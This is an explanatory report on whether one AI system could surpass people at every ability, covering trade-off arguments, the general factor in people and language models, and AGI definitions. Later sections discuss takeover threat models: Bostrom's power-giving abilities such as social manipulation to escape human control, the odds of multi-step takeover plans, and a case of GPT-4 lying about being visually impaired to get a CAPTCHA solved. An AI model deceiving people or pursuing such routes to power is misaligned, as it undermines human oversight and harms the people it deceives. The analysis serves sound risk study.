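The neuroscientist Erik Hoel bases his case against superintelligence on trade-offs. In an essay he first published in 2017 and now keeps on his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, he endorses Kelly's list and traces it to an evolutionary view of intelligence, in which each mind adapts to a particular set of problems. Hoel knows that the No Free Lunch theorems average over every possible problem, regardless of how likely each one is, so he doesn't rely on the mathematics. He proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that whatever adapts a brain or a neural network to some problems handicaps it at others.

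Hoel's main argument compares superintelligence to an organism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there. Such an organism would have to stand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks both can be defined but neither could be built. No single network, he wrote, would play perfect Go, spot two matching pixels in the noise of a television screen, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination.

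The analogy uses the wrong standard, because Hoel's superorganism has to beat every specialist at its own speciality, whereas a superhuman AI only has to beat people. As one reader commented on the essay, there may be a boundary beyond which any gain in one ability reduces another, but humans could be a long way inside it. Similarly, machines can be very fast by human standards even though nothing travels faster than light.

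The three-ability example from the comparison of minds illustrates the reader's point. In it, a mind divides a fixed number of points among three abilities, each capped at 10. The human has 18 points and puts 6 into each. A machine with 24 points faces the same trade-off. If it puts 8 into each, a specialist with 10 in one ability will beat it at that ability, as Hoel and Kelly would predict, but the machine will still beat the human at all three.

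Trade-offs alone don't rule out superhuman AI. Hoel would also have to show that the human budget is close to the largest possible. In a later note to the essay, he concedes that single systems now do well at many tasks without the switching between modules he had described. He expects human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### Do specialised systems win?

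Kelly states the trade-off as a rule of engineering on The Technium. He writes that a "do everything" mind can't do things as well as specialised agents can, much as a Swiss army knife does many jobs but none very well. That was a fair description of AI in 2017. Since then, researchers have directly compared general models with specialised ones, most often in programming and medicine.

OpenAI made one such comparison on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It had prepared a model for the contest, o1-ioi, with hand-designed strategies for choosing which of its many solutions to submit. Its later general model, o3, had no such strategies. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 beat o1-ioi and passed the gold-medal threshold with only 50 submissions. During training, o3 had learned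 on its own to check answers by writing a slow but simple program for the same problem and comparing the results. But o3 was the newer model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of specialising.

A result from September 2026 favours specialists. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a general version of a model that scored 304 points on IOI problems, or 502 after five rounds of refining its answers. A later version, built specifically for the 2026 contest using lessons from the general one, beat the highest human score. The specialist was itself a language model with extra training, so it owed much of its ability to general training.

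Medical tests show a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by how often each beat the others. On questions with checkable answers, general models took the first seven places, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, came eighth. On open-ended questions, Baichuan M3 came third, behind two versions of GPT-5.

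Yet medical training improved models on almost every measure compared with the general models they started from, and the small medical model Baichuan-M2 beat some much larger general ones. The medical model Baichuan M3 and a general model from the Qwen3 family both have 235 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The general model scored slightly higher on checkable questions, by 60.3% to 59.8%, but the medical model led on open-ended ones by 56.8% to 51.6%.

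Other medical studies differ on whether specialised or general models do better. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), the specialised model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to much larger general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.2%. It was strong on factual recall but weaker at planning patients' care, where it scored 81.7% and the leading general models about 96%. *BRIDGE* (2025), which tested models on real clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts. It attributes this partly to their being built on outdated models and partly to their being trained on journal articles instead of patient records. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found general models a viable alternative to specialised ones on unusual kinds of medical image. The specialised models transferred poorly to images unlike those in their training.

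However, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports that experts put OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, first when they judged answers to real questions from clinicians.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because they hold different factors constant. If two developers start from the same model and one trains it further for a single job, the specialised model usually does that job better, so this part of Kelly's claim holds up. But the largest companies put far more data and computing power into their general models than other developers put into theirs, and they replace them often. A specialised model built on last year's model can therefore do worse at its own job than this year's general model.

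General models also fall far short of specialized ones at some jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, whose designers tailored its structure and training to predicting the shapes of proteins, and doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry could match it. LeCun tells Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he hopes for more generic ones.

Even if specialized AI systems beat general ones at every task, this would do little to support Kelly's wider case, because the specialized systems are machines too. For example, a chess program might beat a general AI at chess, but a human player could still lose to both.

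### General systems that use specialists

A general system doesn't have to match a specialist if it can call on one. A language model can play chess as well as a chess program by giving the program each position and playing the move it returns. If the model can run AlphaFold, it can predict protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does. When no suitable tool exists, a model that can write software may be able to make one. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves remark that programming a computer to play chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human player ever, is "not particularly difficult".

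Their paper allows for this. It says an all-round AI would fall short of the protein specialist unless it specialises internally, for example by sending each query to a part of itself that handles that kind of task. Many large models already work this way. The paper presents them as proof that specialisation wins, but they are equally good evidence that one system can have both breadth and specialised skill. The paper also recommends building strong specialists and, where necessary, combining them into larger systems.

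Choosing the right specialist is itself a skill, but a learner can do it with little loss. Goldblum and colleagues studied a program that tries many learning methods on part of the data and keeps whichever best predicts the rest. Even with a large number of methods to choose from, the program lost little by choosing wrongly, and the gains in accuracy soon outweighed that loss. A collection of specialists with a good selector behaves like a single learner that does well at many things.

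A model with a chess program attached can count as one mind by Kelly's own standard, since he describes the human mind as a society of minds made up of many kinds of thinking and still counts it as a single mind. He could reply that the model and the program are two entities and that his prediction was about one, but that distinction would matter little to someone competing with both together.

Tools help only with tasks for which somebody has built, or could build, a good one. People can use chess programs and AlphaFold too, so a general AI with tools isn't automatically ahead of a person with the same tools. To do better than that person, it has to be better at the work the tools don't do, such as noticing what a problem needs, choosing a method and judging whether the answer makes sense.

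## Do mental abilities rise together, in people and in AI systems?

Whether one system could surpass people at everything depends largely on whether abilities improve together. In the example with 20 abilities, the chance of surpassing people at all of them was 12% if the outcomes were independent and 90% if they all had to be the same. Psychologists have studied a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better at picturing shapes, remembering lists and reacting quickly.

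A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of that size allows many exceptions, but it is evidence against the simplest version of the trade-off argument. If everyone had the same total ability to divide among skills, people who were good with words would be worse with shapes. They are usually better with shapes, so people's totals must differ by enough to outweigh any trade-off.

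### From correlations to a general factor

Psychologists summarise these correlations with a general factor, called g, which gives each person a single score. The arithmetic is easiest to see with three tests. Suppose that a large group of people takes them and that each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes 3 in total. A method called principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that spreads people out most, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The three tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of the weighted sum is

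(1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)) / 3 = 2.

One number per person therefore accounts for 2 of the 3 units of variance, or two thirds. The other two components account for half a unit each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for one third of the variance.

Factor analysis, the method Spearman pioneered, gives a different figure for the same scores. It assumes that a hidden variable influences all three tests, and it excludes variation specific to any one test. Each test must correlate with the hidden variable at about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 gives the observed correlation of 0.5 between tests. The hidden variable therefore accounts for half of the variance in each test. Since the same data can yield 67% or 50%, percentages from studies that use different methods are only roughly comparable.

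In human samples, the general factor (g) accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores, according to Ilić and Gignac. It depends little on the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that when researchers calculate g from two sets of tests designed by different people, the two versions correlate above 0.95. The general factor also predicts how well people do at school and at work.

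### What g leaves open

Factor analysis works on differences between people, so it can miss abilities that everyone shares. If everyone had equally good memories, memory tests would add nothing to g, even though people need memory to do mental arithmetic.

A general factor also doesn't prove that there is a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small, unrelated abilities could produce a general factor. Suppose a mind has 100 such abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will typically share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Three such tests reproduce the example above, with a first component that explains about two thirds of the variance, although none of the 100 abilities is general. Another theory is that abilities help each other develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading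 easier. The statistical pattern is well established, but its cause is disputed. Krakauer calls the pattern "psychometric g" and distinguishes it from "psychological g", a single capacity that would cause it.

The pattern also need not hold for machines. People who are quick at arithmetic tend to know more words, but a pocket calculator does arithmetic quickly and has no vocabulary.

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, thought that g obscured important differences between abilities. In his 1983 book *Frames of Mind* he proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature. As evidence, he pointed to brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare the rest, and to prodigies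 who are exceptional at only one thing.

Gardner's theory is popular with teachers, but most researchers who study mental testing reject it. They object that he supplied no tests that could prove him wrong, and that some of his intelligences are really talents or personality traits. The intelligences are also not very separate. In 2006 Beth Visser and two colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight. Scores on the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests correlated substantially with a general factor, while scores on the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests correlated more weakly. Still, the cases of injury and the prodigies Gardner cited show that a person can be strong in one ability and weak in others that usually accompany it. This matters more for machines, because a developer can train a machine for a single task.

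General factors also appear in other species. Ilić and Gignac mention studies of orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer adds mice. A dog that is good at one kind of problem tends to be good at others. But each study compares animals of the same species, so the results give no way to rank a dog against an octopus. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could still be right that abilities correlate poorly across species.

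### AI models as test-takers

Researchers have since run the same analysis on AI models, using benchmarks instead of mental tests. An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), applied factor analysis to a range of language tasks. Ilić and Gignac took their scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Krakauer collected results for major models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had complete scores on his five main benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covered a wider set of newer tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

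| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | tasks from the HELM benchmark | 33% of the variance the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |

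In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found a similar pattern across about 100 models. Three components accounted for roughly 97% of the variance, and the first accounted for most of that.

The study of 29 models stands out because it found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) instead of one. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so models that were strong in comprehension tended to be strong in the other two.

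In Ilić and Gignac's sample, all 66 correlations between the 12 tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, well above the human figure. The average is higher partly because some benchmarks have thousands of questions and models don't get tired, so luck affects their scores less than it affects people's. Among the six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human test battery, since none covered spatial ability. But even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

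### One score for each model

Epoch AI uses this agreement between tests to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. A plain average wouldn't work, because few models have taken the same tests, and older tests become too easy to separate new models. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), instead gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

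score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. With a slope of 0.1, chosen for illustration, a model 10 points above the difficulty should get 73% and one 20 points above it 88%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared through a third that shares a test with each. GPT-5 has a capability of 150 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has one of about 162, but the units are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean the newer model is 8% more intelligent.

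An index like this is useful only if benchmarks mostly agree on which models are better, and Epoch AI finds that they do. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance, in the differences that the main component doesn't explain. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but worse at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore calls the component "Claudiness", and attributes it to Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

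Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although such training could also help with other tasks.

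### Age, size and family

Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart inflates the correlations between tasks, because such models differ on almost any task. Similarly, reading, throwing and arithmetic correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen because older children are better at all three. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. When he removed this trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but every correlation stayed positive. Models that do well for their release date on one task therefore tend to do well for their release date on others.

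A model's size also affects many scores at once. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's parameter count, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. This shared effect makes it hard to tell whether the abilities depend on each other. That question matters less to a forecaster, since a single change that improved every ability would count against Kevin Kelly's prediction however it worked.

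Many models are also closely related. If a sample contained a hundred near-copies of one good model and a hundred of one bad model, every pair of tests would correlate almost perfectly. Ilić and Gignac guarded against this by cutting their sample from 3,862 models to 591, and two larger samples gave similar results. Shared training data is harder to deal with, because most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also know which benchmarks outsiders will use to judge their models.

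Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among later ones, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. But these groups contained only eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer treats such results as provisional.

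He also reports that once he subtracts the general factor, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks turn negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. Krakauer's five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so subtracting it makes each model's leftover scores add up to roughly zero. A model with a positive leftover score on one test must then have a negative one on another, and the average correlation will be near −0.25 whether or not models specialise. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlates with short programming tasks.

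### A weakness that every model shares

AI models can show a strong general factor even if they all fail at the same thing. If every model scores zero on some ability, the scores don't vary, so that ability drops out of the analysis, just as memory would in a study of people if everyone's were identical. Finding such a weakness requires comparing models with people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities worth 10 points each. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses.

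| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on this list, scoring higher on seven abilities and the same on three. Neither model comes close to dominating an educated adult, because each scores far below the adult's 10 on at least one ability. Both score zero for storing new long-term memories, meaning that they can't retain what they learn in one conversation until the next week. The scale stops at 10, so it doesn't show how far a model exceeds the adult at mathematics.

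Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their equal weights are one choice among many and that the total can mislead. For example, a system with 90 points but no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate ability in every domain and compares ways of averaging the ten scores. Under the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply, GPT-5's single zero would make its total zero.

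Developers often work around such gaps. They paste a project's whole history into the model's input to make up for its missing memory, or give it a search engine because it misremembers facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a system look more general than it is. They also object that long inputs are expensive and don't scale to work that depends on days or weeks of accumulated context.

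### Are the weak areas closing?

As of August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Separate tests of particular weaknesses are more recent, and several show fast improvement.

For example, AI models succeed at competition mathematics but have trouble telling the time, according to Lynch (2026) in *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's annual report on AI. On ClockBench, a set of 180 analogue clock faces, the best model was right 13.3% of the time in September 2025, compared with 89.1% for people. A year later the best score was 66.7%, according to Illingworth (2026) in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*.

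Progress was faster still on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people who are new to the game. The best models scored 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026 and 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The July model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

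The low scores in July came partly from the way the test was run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows the same effect in a later model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also reuse its previous reasoning. It needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

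So software around a model can supply some of the memory the model lacks, at least for the length of a game. The games don't test whether a model can learn a job over several weeks, which is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by long-term memory.

Vision is improving but still lags. On simple questions written by Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind, pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking time helped much less with pictures than with text. Physical work is further behind. Lynch reported in April 2026 that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, such as folding clothes and washing dishes.

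Other gaps are becoming harder to identify. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He finds that it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, but says that these weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. A benchmark of simple questions would miss such weaknesses.

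### The chance of surpassing people at everything

Correlation makes a large difference in the example with 20 abilities. The chance on each ability is still 90%, and the system's results are assumed to follow a bell curve. If they correlate at 0.5, as human test scores do, the chance of surpassing people at all 20 rises from 12% to about 48%. At 0.75, close to the figures for AI benchmarks, it is about 65%. These estimates are rough, because the benchmark figures describe differences between existing models, while the calculation depends on how abilities will move together in future ones.

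Correlation matters much less for superhuman AI in Bostrom's sense, which allows exceptions. An AI's chance of surpassing people at at least 18 of the 20 is 68% if the outcomes are independent and about 74% if they correlate at 0.5.

The prediction that no system will ever do everything better than people depends most on the hardest ability. If a system has only a 30% chance of surpassing people at housework, its chance of surpassing them at everything can't exceed 30%, however closely the other 19 abilities move together. In Epoch AI's deep world, progress on other abilities would eventually raise that 30%, while in its contingent world somebody would have to pay for the improvement directly. Epoch AI doubts that anything rules this out in principle, but expects progress on every ability to last only as long as developers can afford to keep working on them all.

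## Would an AI with uneven abilities be less dangerous?

Kevin Kelly argued that we need not fear an AI takeover because intelligence has many dimensions. Suppose he is right that no single system will ever do everything better than people. That would remove the danger only if an AI had to be better at everything to do great harm.

CITP's 2017 reply to Kelly, on Princeton's technology policy blog, argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five of his claims are true. A superintelligent machine doesn't have to think like a human or have unlimited abilities, because it "only needs to outperform us". The post predicts that machines will do this gradually, in more and more dimensions.

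To win a contest with people, a machine only needs to outperform them at the abilities that decide the contest. An army can win a war even if its soldiers cook worse than the enemy's. The danger therefore depends on which abilities give power over people, and on how far ahead an AI could get in those.

### Abilities that bring power

Bostrom's book lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them:

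- intelligence amplification, to make itself more capable
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal computers and money
- technology research, to create weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, to earn money

Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. But an AI might not need to start with all of the six superpowers he lists. One that was extremely good at AI research might use that ability to give itself the social skills it lacked.

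*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) sets out to refute Bostrom's argument, but it concludes that an intelligence explosion requires only the few abilities involved in improving intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that an AI could threaten national security even if it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car. It recommends basing policy on a few critical abilities, including sophisticated cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research, instead of on whether a system counts as AGI.

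The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence brings a corresponding gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superhuman AI and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. In a review quoted in the reading guide, Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't rule over them. This is a good objection to arguments about intelligence in general, but it is weaker against Bostrom's list of abilities, because an AI that could break into most computers or out-earn most companies would already have power.

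### Savant systems

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) uses the term "savant systems" for AIs that are superhuman at some things and far below people at others, and argues that language models already qualify. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, which no person can do, but they also routinely make up facts in a way that people don't.

Schneider thinks AI need not pass through human-like AGI on the way to superintelligence. To match a person's mix of abilities, a language model would have to get worse at the things it does best, and no developer has a reason to make it worse. People who watch for a machine that performs like a human could therefore overlook a very capable one that doesn't.

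Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and consider savant systems much likelier than a general superintelligence. (They add that many autistic people object to the word "savant", and they prefer the term "strange intelligence".)

Several AI systems with uneven abilities could also make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith allows the dangerous system to consist of many smaller ones working together. For example, a system skilled at hacking might work with one skilled at persuasion to do something neither could do alone.

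### How weak areas could protect people

Sceptics can grant all this and still argue that an AI's weak areas would protect people in practice. Taking over the world would require a long plan, and a plan fails if any essential step fails. *The bullseye framework*, an essay by a computational physicist who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, says that even a supposedly minimal takeover scenario has "four or five different wildly difficult steps", one of which is inventing microscopic factories from scratch.

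The essay also gives a reason to expect weak areas. Developers remove the flaws that affect an AI's main job and leave many of the others. Similarly, the chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories that did not harm his chess. An AI built for some ordinary purpose might have flaws that would matter only if it tried to conquer the planet.

One weak step can make a whole plan likely to fail. Suppose a plan has five steps, and an AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of four steps but only a 5% chance at the fifth. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 4%.

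| Change to the plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The AI becomes perfect at the four strong steps | 5% |
| A human helper does the weak step, with a 90% chance of success | 73% |
| The AI makes up to 20 independent attempts | 56% |
| The AI keeps trying, but each failure halves the next attempt's chance | 8% at most |

Making the AI better at what it already does well hardly helps, because the plan can't succeed more than 5% of the time with the weak step in it. A long plan is also likely to fail even without a weak step. If it had 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, it would succeed only 36% of the time.

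The calculation assumes that the AI can't switch to another plan. But the AI could look for one that avoids its weak areas, as a poor public speaker might campaign by letter. The sceptic's argument is strongest if every way of gaining power requires something the AI does badly.

One commenter on the essay thought this unlikely, because companies will want AI that can run large organisations and so will train it in planning, persuasion, engineering and cybersecurity, skills a takeover would also need. Another replied that specialised systems would still be the best at each of these skills, and that a rogue AI's chances depend on how it compares with the people and other AIs around it.

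### Human helpers

The human helper brings the largest improvement in the table. People already fill such gaps in ordinary work. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* describes an AI that did twelve work-years of reviewing scientific studies in two days, more accurately than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, yet the work still needed a human expert.

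An AI that needs help may be able to hire a person. Schneider mentions a case in which GPT-4 got someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, by claiming to be visually impaired. The task took little skill, and a simple lie was enough to get it done.

Finding helpers for a serious crime would be harder. They take time to recruit, and they may refuse or go to the police. If there is a one-in-three chance that the helper in the example reports the plan and stops it, its chance of success drops from 73% to 49%. A plan that needs hundreds of helpers would be much easier to expose.

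Uneven abilities protect mainly against an AI acting on its own. A criminal gang or a government that uses AI as a tool already has people to do whatever the AI can't. The protection is then much weaker, because the AI only has to be good at the step its users couldn't manage.

### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts help an AI only if its failures are partly bad luck. If it can't do the weak step at all, more attempts won't help. Failures also put people on guard. *The bullseye framework* calls a failed takeover a "warning shot" and predicts that it would lead to more monitoring, better security and more safety research. In the table, an AI whose chance of success halves after every failure has at most an 8% chance of ever succeeding, however many times it tries.

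Another commenter objected that if one AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. The author answered that destroying the world would be harder by then. People's safety would depend on whether their defences improve faster than AI does. The essay's optimistic conclusion also depends on the first serious attempt failing and on people responding well to it.

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, said in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that AI is easier to use where everyone cooperates, as in a research team, than where an opponent is trying to trick it. This weakness is relevant to a takeover attempt, which would face many determined opponents. But people also want to use AI to defend themselves, and attackers could try to trick those systems in the same way.

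Toner expects AI's abilities to stay uneven, but thinks the near future could still be disruptive and risky. She thinks much depends on which abilities arrive first. If AI gets good at attacking computers before it gets good at protecting them, its weakness at other tasks won't make it much less dangerous.

### People with AI tools

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different sceptical answer. They agree that the relevant comparison is of power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. But they argue that people have always gained power by using tools and that AI is one of those tools, so AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

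Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. Machines win at chess largely because they are fast, but most tasks don't demand such speed. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool and stay in charge of the whole task. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think these tasks involve so much chance that people are already close to the best possible performance.

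If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, Bostrom's list loses one of its most worrying entries. But their general argument assumes that people have AI tools they can trust and that are about as good as the ones they face. They themselves say that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If the same became true of another decisive ability, people would have to rely on AI to protect them from AI. The essay also leaves out military AI, where some of the decisive abilities would matter most.

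### The case of hacking

Hacking has the most direct evidence of any item on Bostrom's list. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was skilled at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure important software. In October the company gave qualifying security professionals wider access to its most capable models, in three tiers.

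Anthropic calls Mythos Preview a general-purpose model and attributes its strength in security to its broader skill with complex software. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, doubted that the model was AGI but thought the question was a "red herring". He wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that AI "doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm".

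An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the two abilities separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally capable, partly because they were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

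The evidence about finding weaknesses is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model may be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it.

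Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole cyberattack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

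If the steps were independent and equally hard, finishing the attack 30% of the time would imply a success rate of about 96% per step. Small chances of failure at each step still add up over a long attack, as the sceptics say. But software can easily try again, and four independent attempts at 30% each would give a 76% chance of at least one success.

Real networks would be harder targets. AISI gave the model access to the simulated network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended systems on its own once it has access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model got stuck on a second simulation, but Epoch AI says AISI has since reported that the version released in April finished that one too, in 3 of 10 attempts.

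Some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, caused no catastrophe when OpenAI released it. This is some evidence that high scores on these tests don't lead directly to damage. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which is better at exploitation and had a restricted release. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like these became widely available, organisations would have to fix vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

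### What a test result can prove

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against judging an AI's overall ability from a few results. Their main example is image-recognition software, which can give a wildly wrong answer when researchers alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence, but critics have taken the software's errors as proof that it understands nothing. One absurd mistake might place a system far below people on a single scale of intelligence, but it shows only a specific weakness if intelligence has many dimensions.

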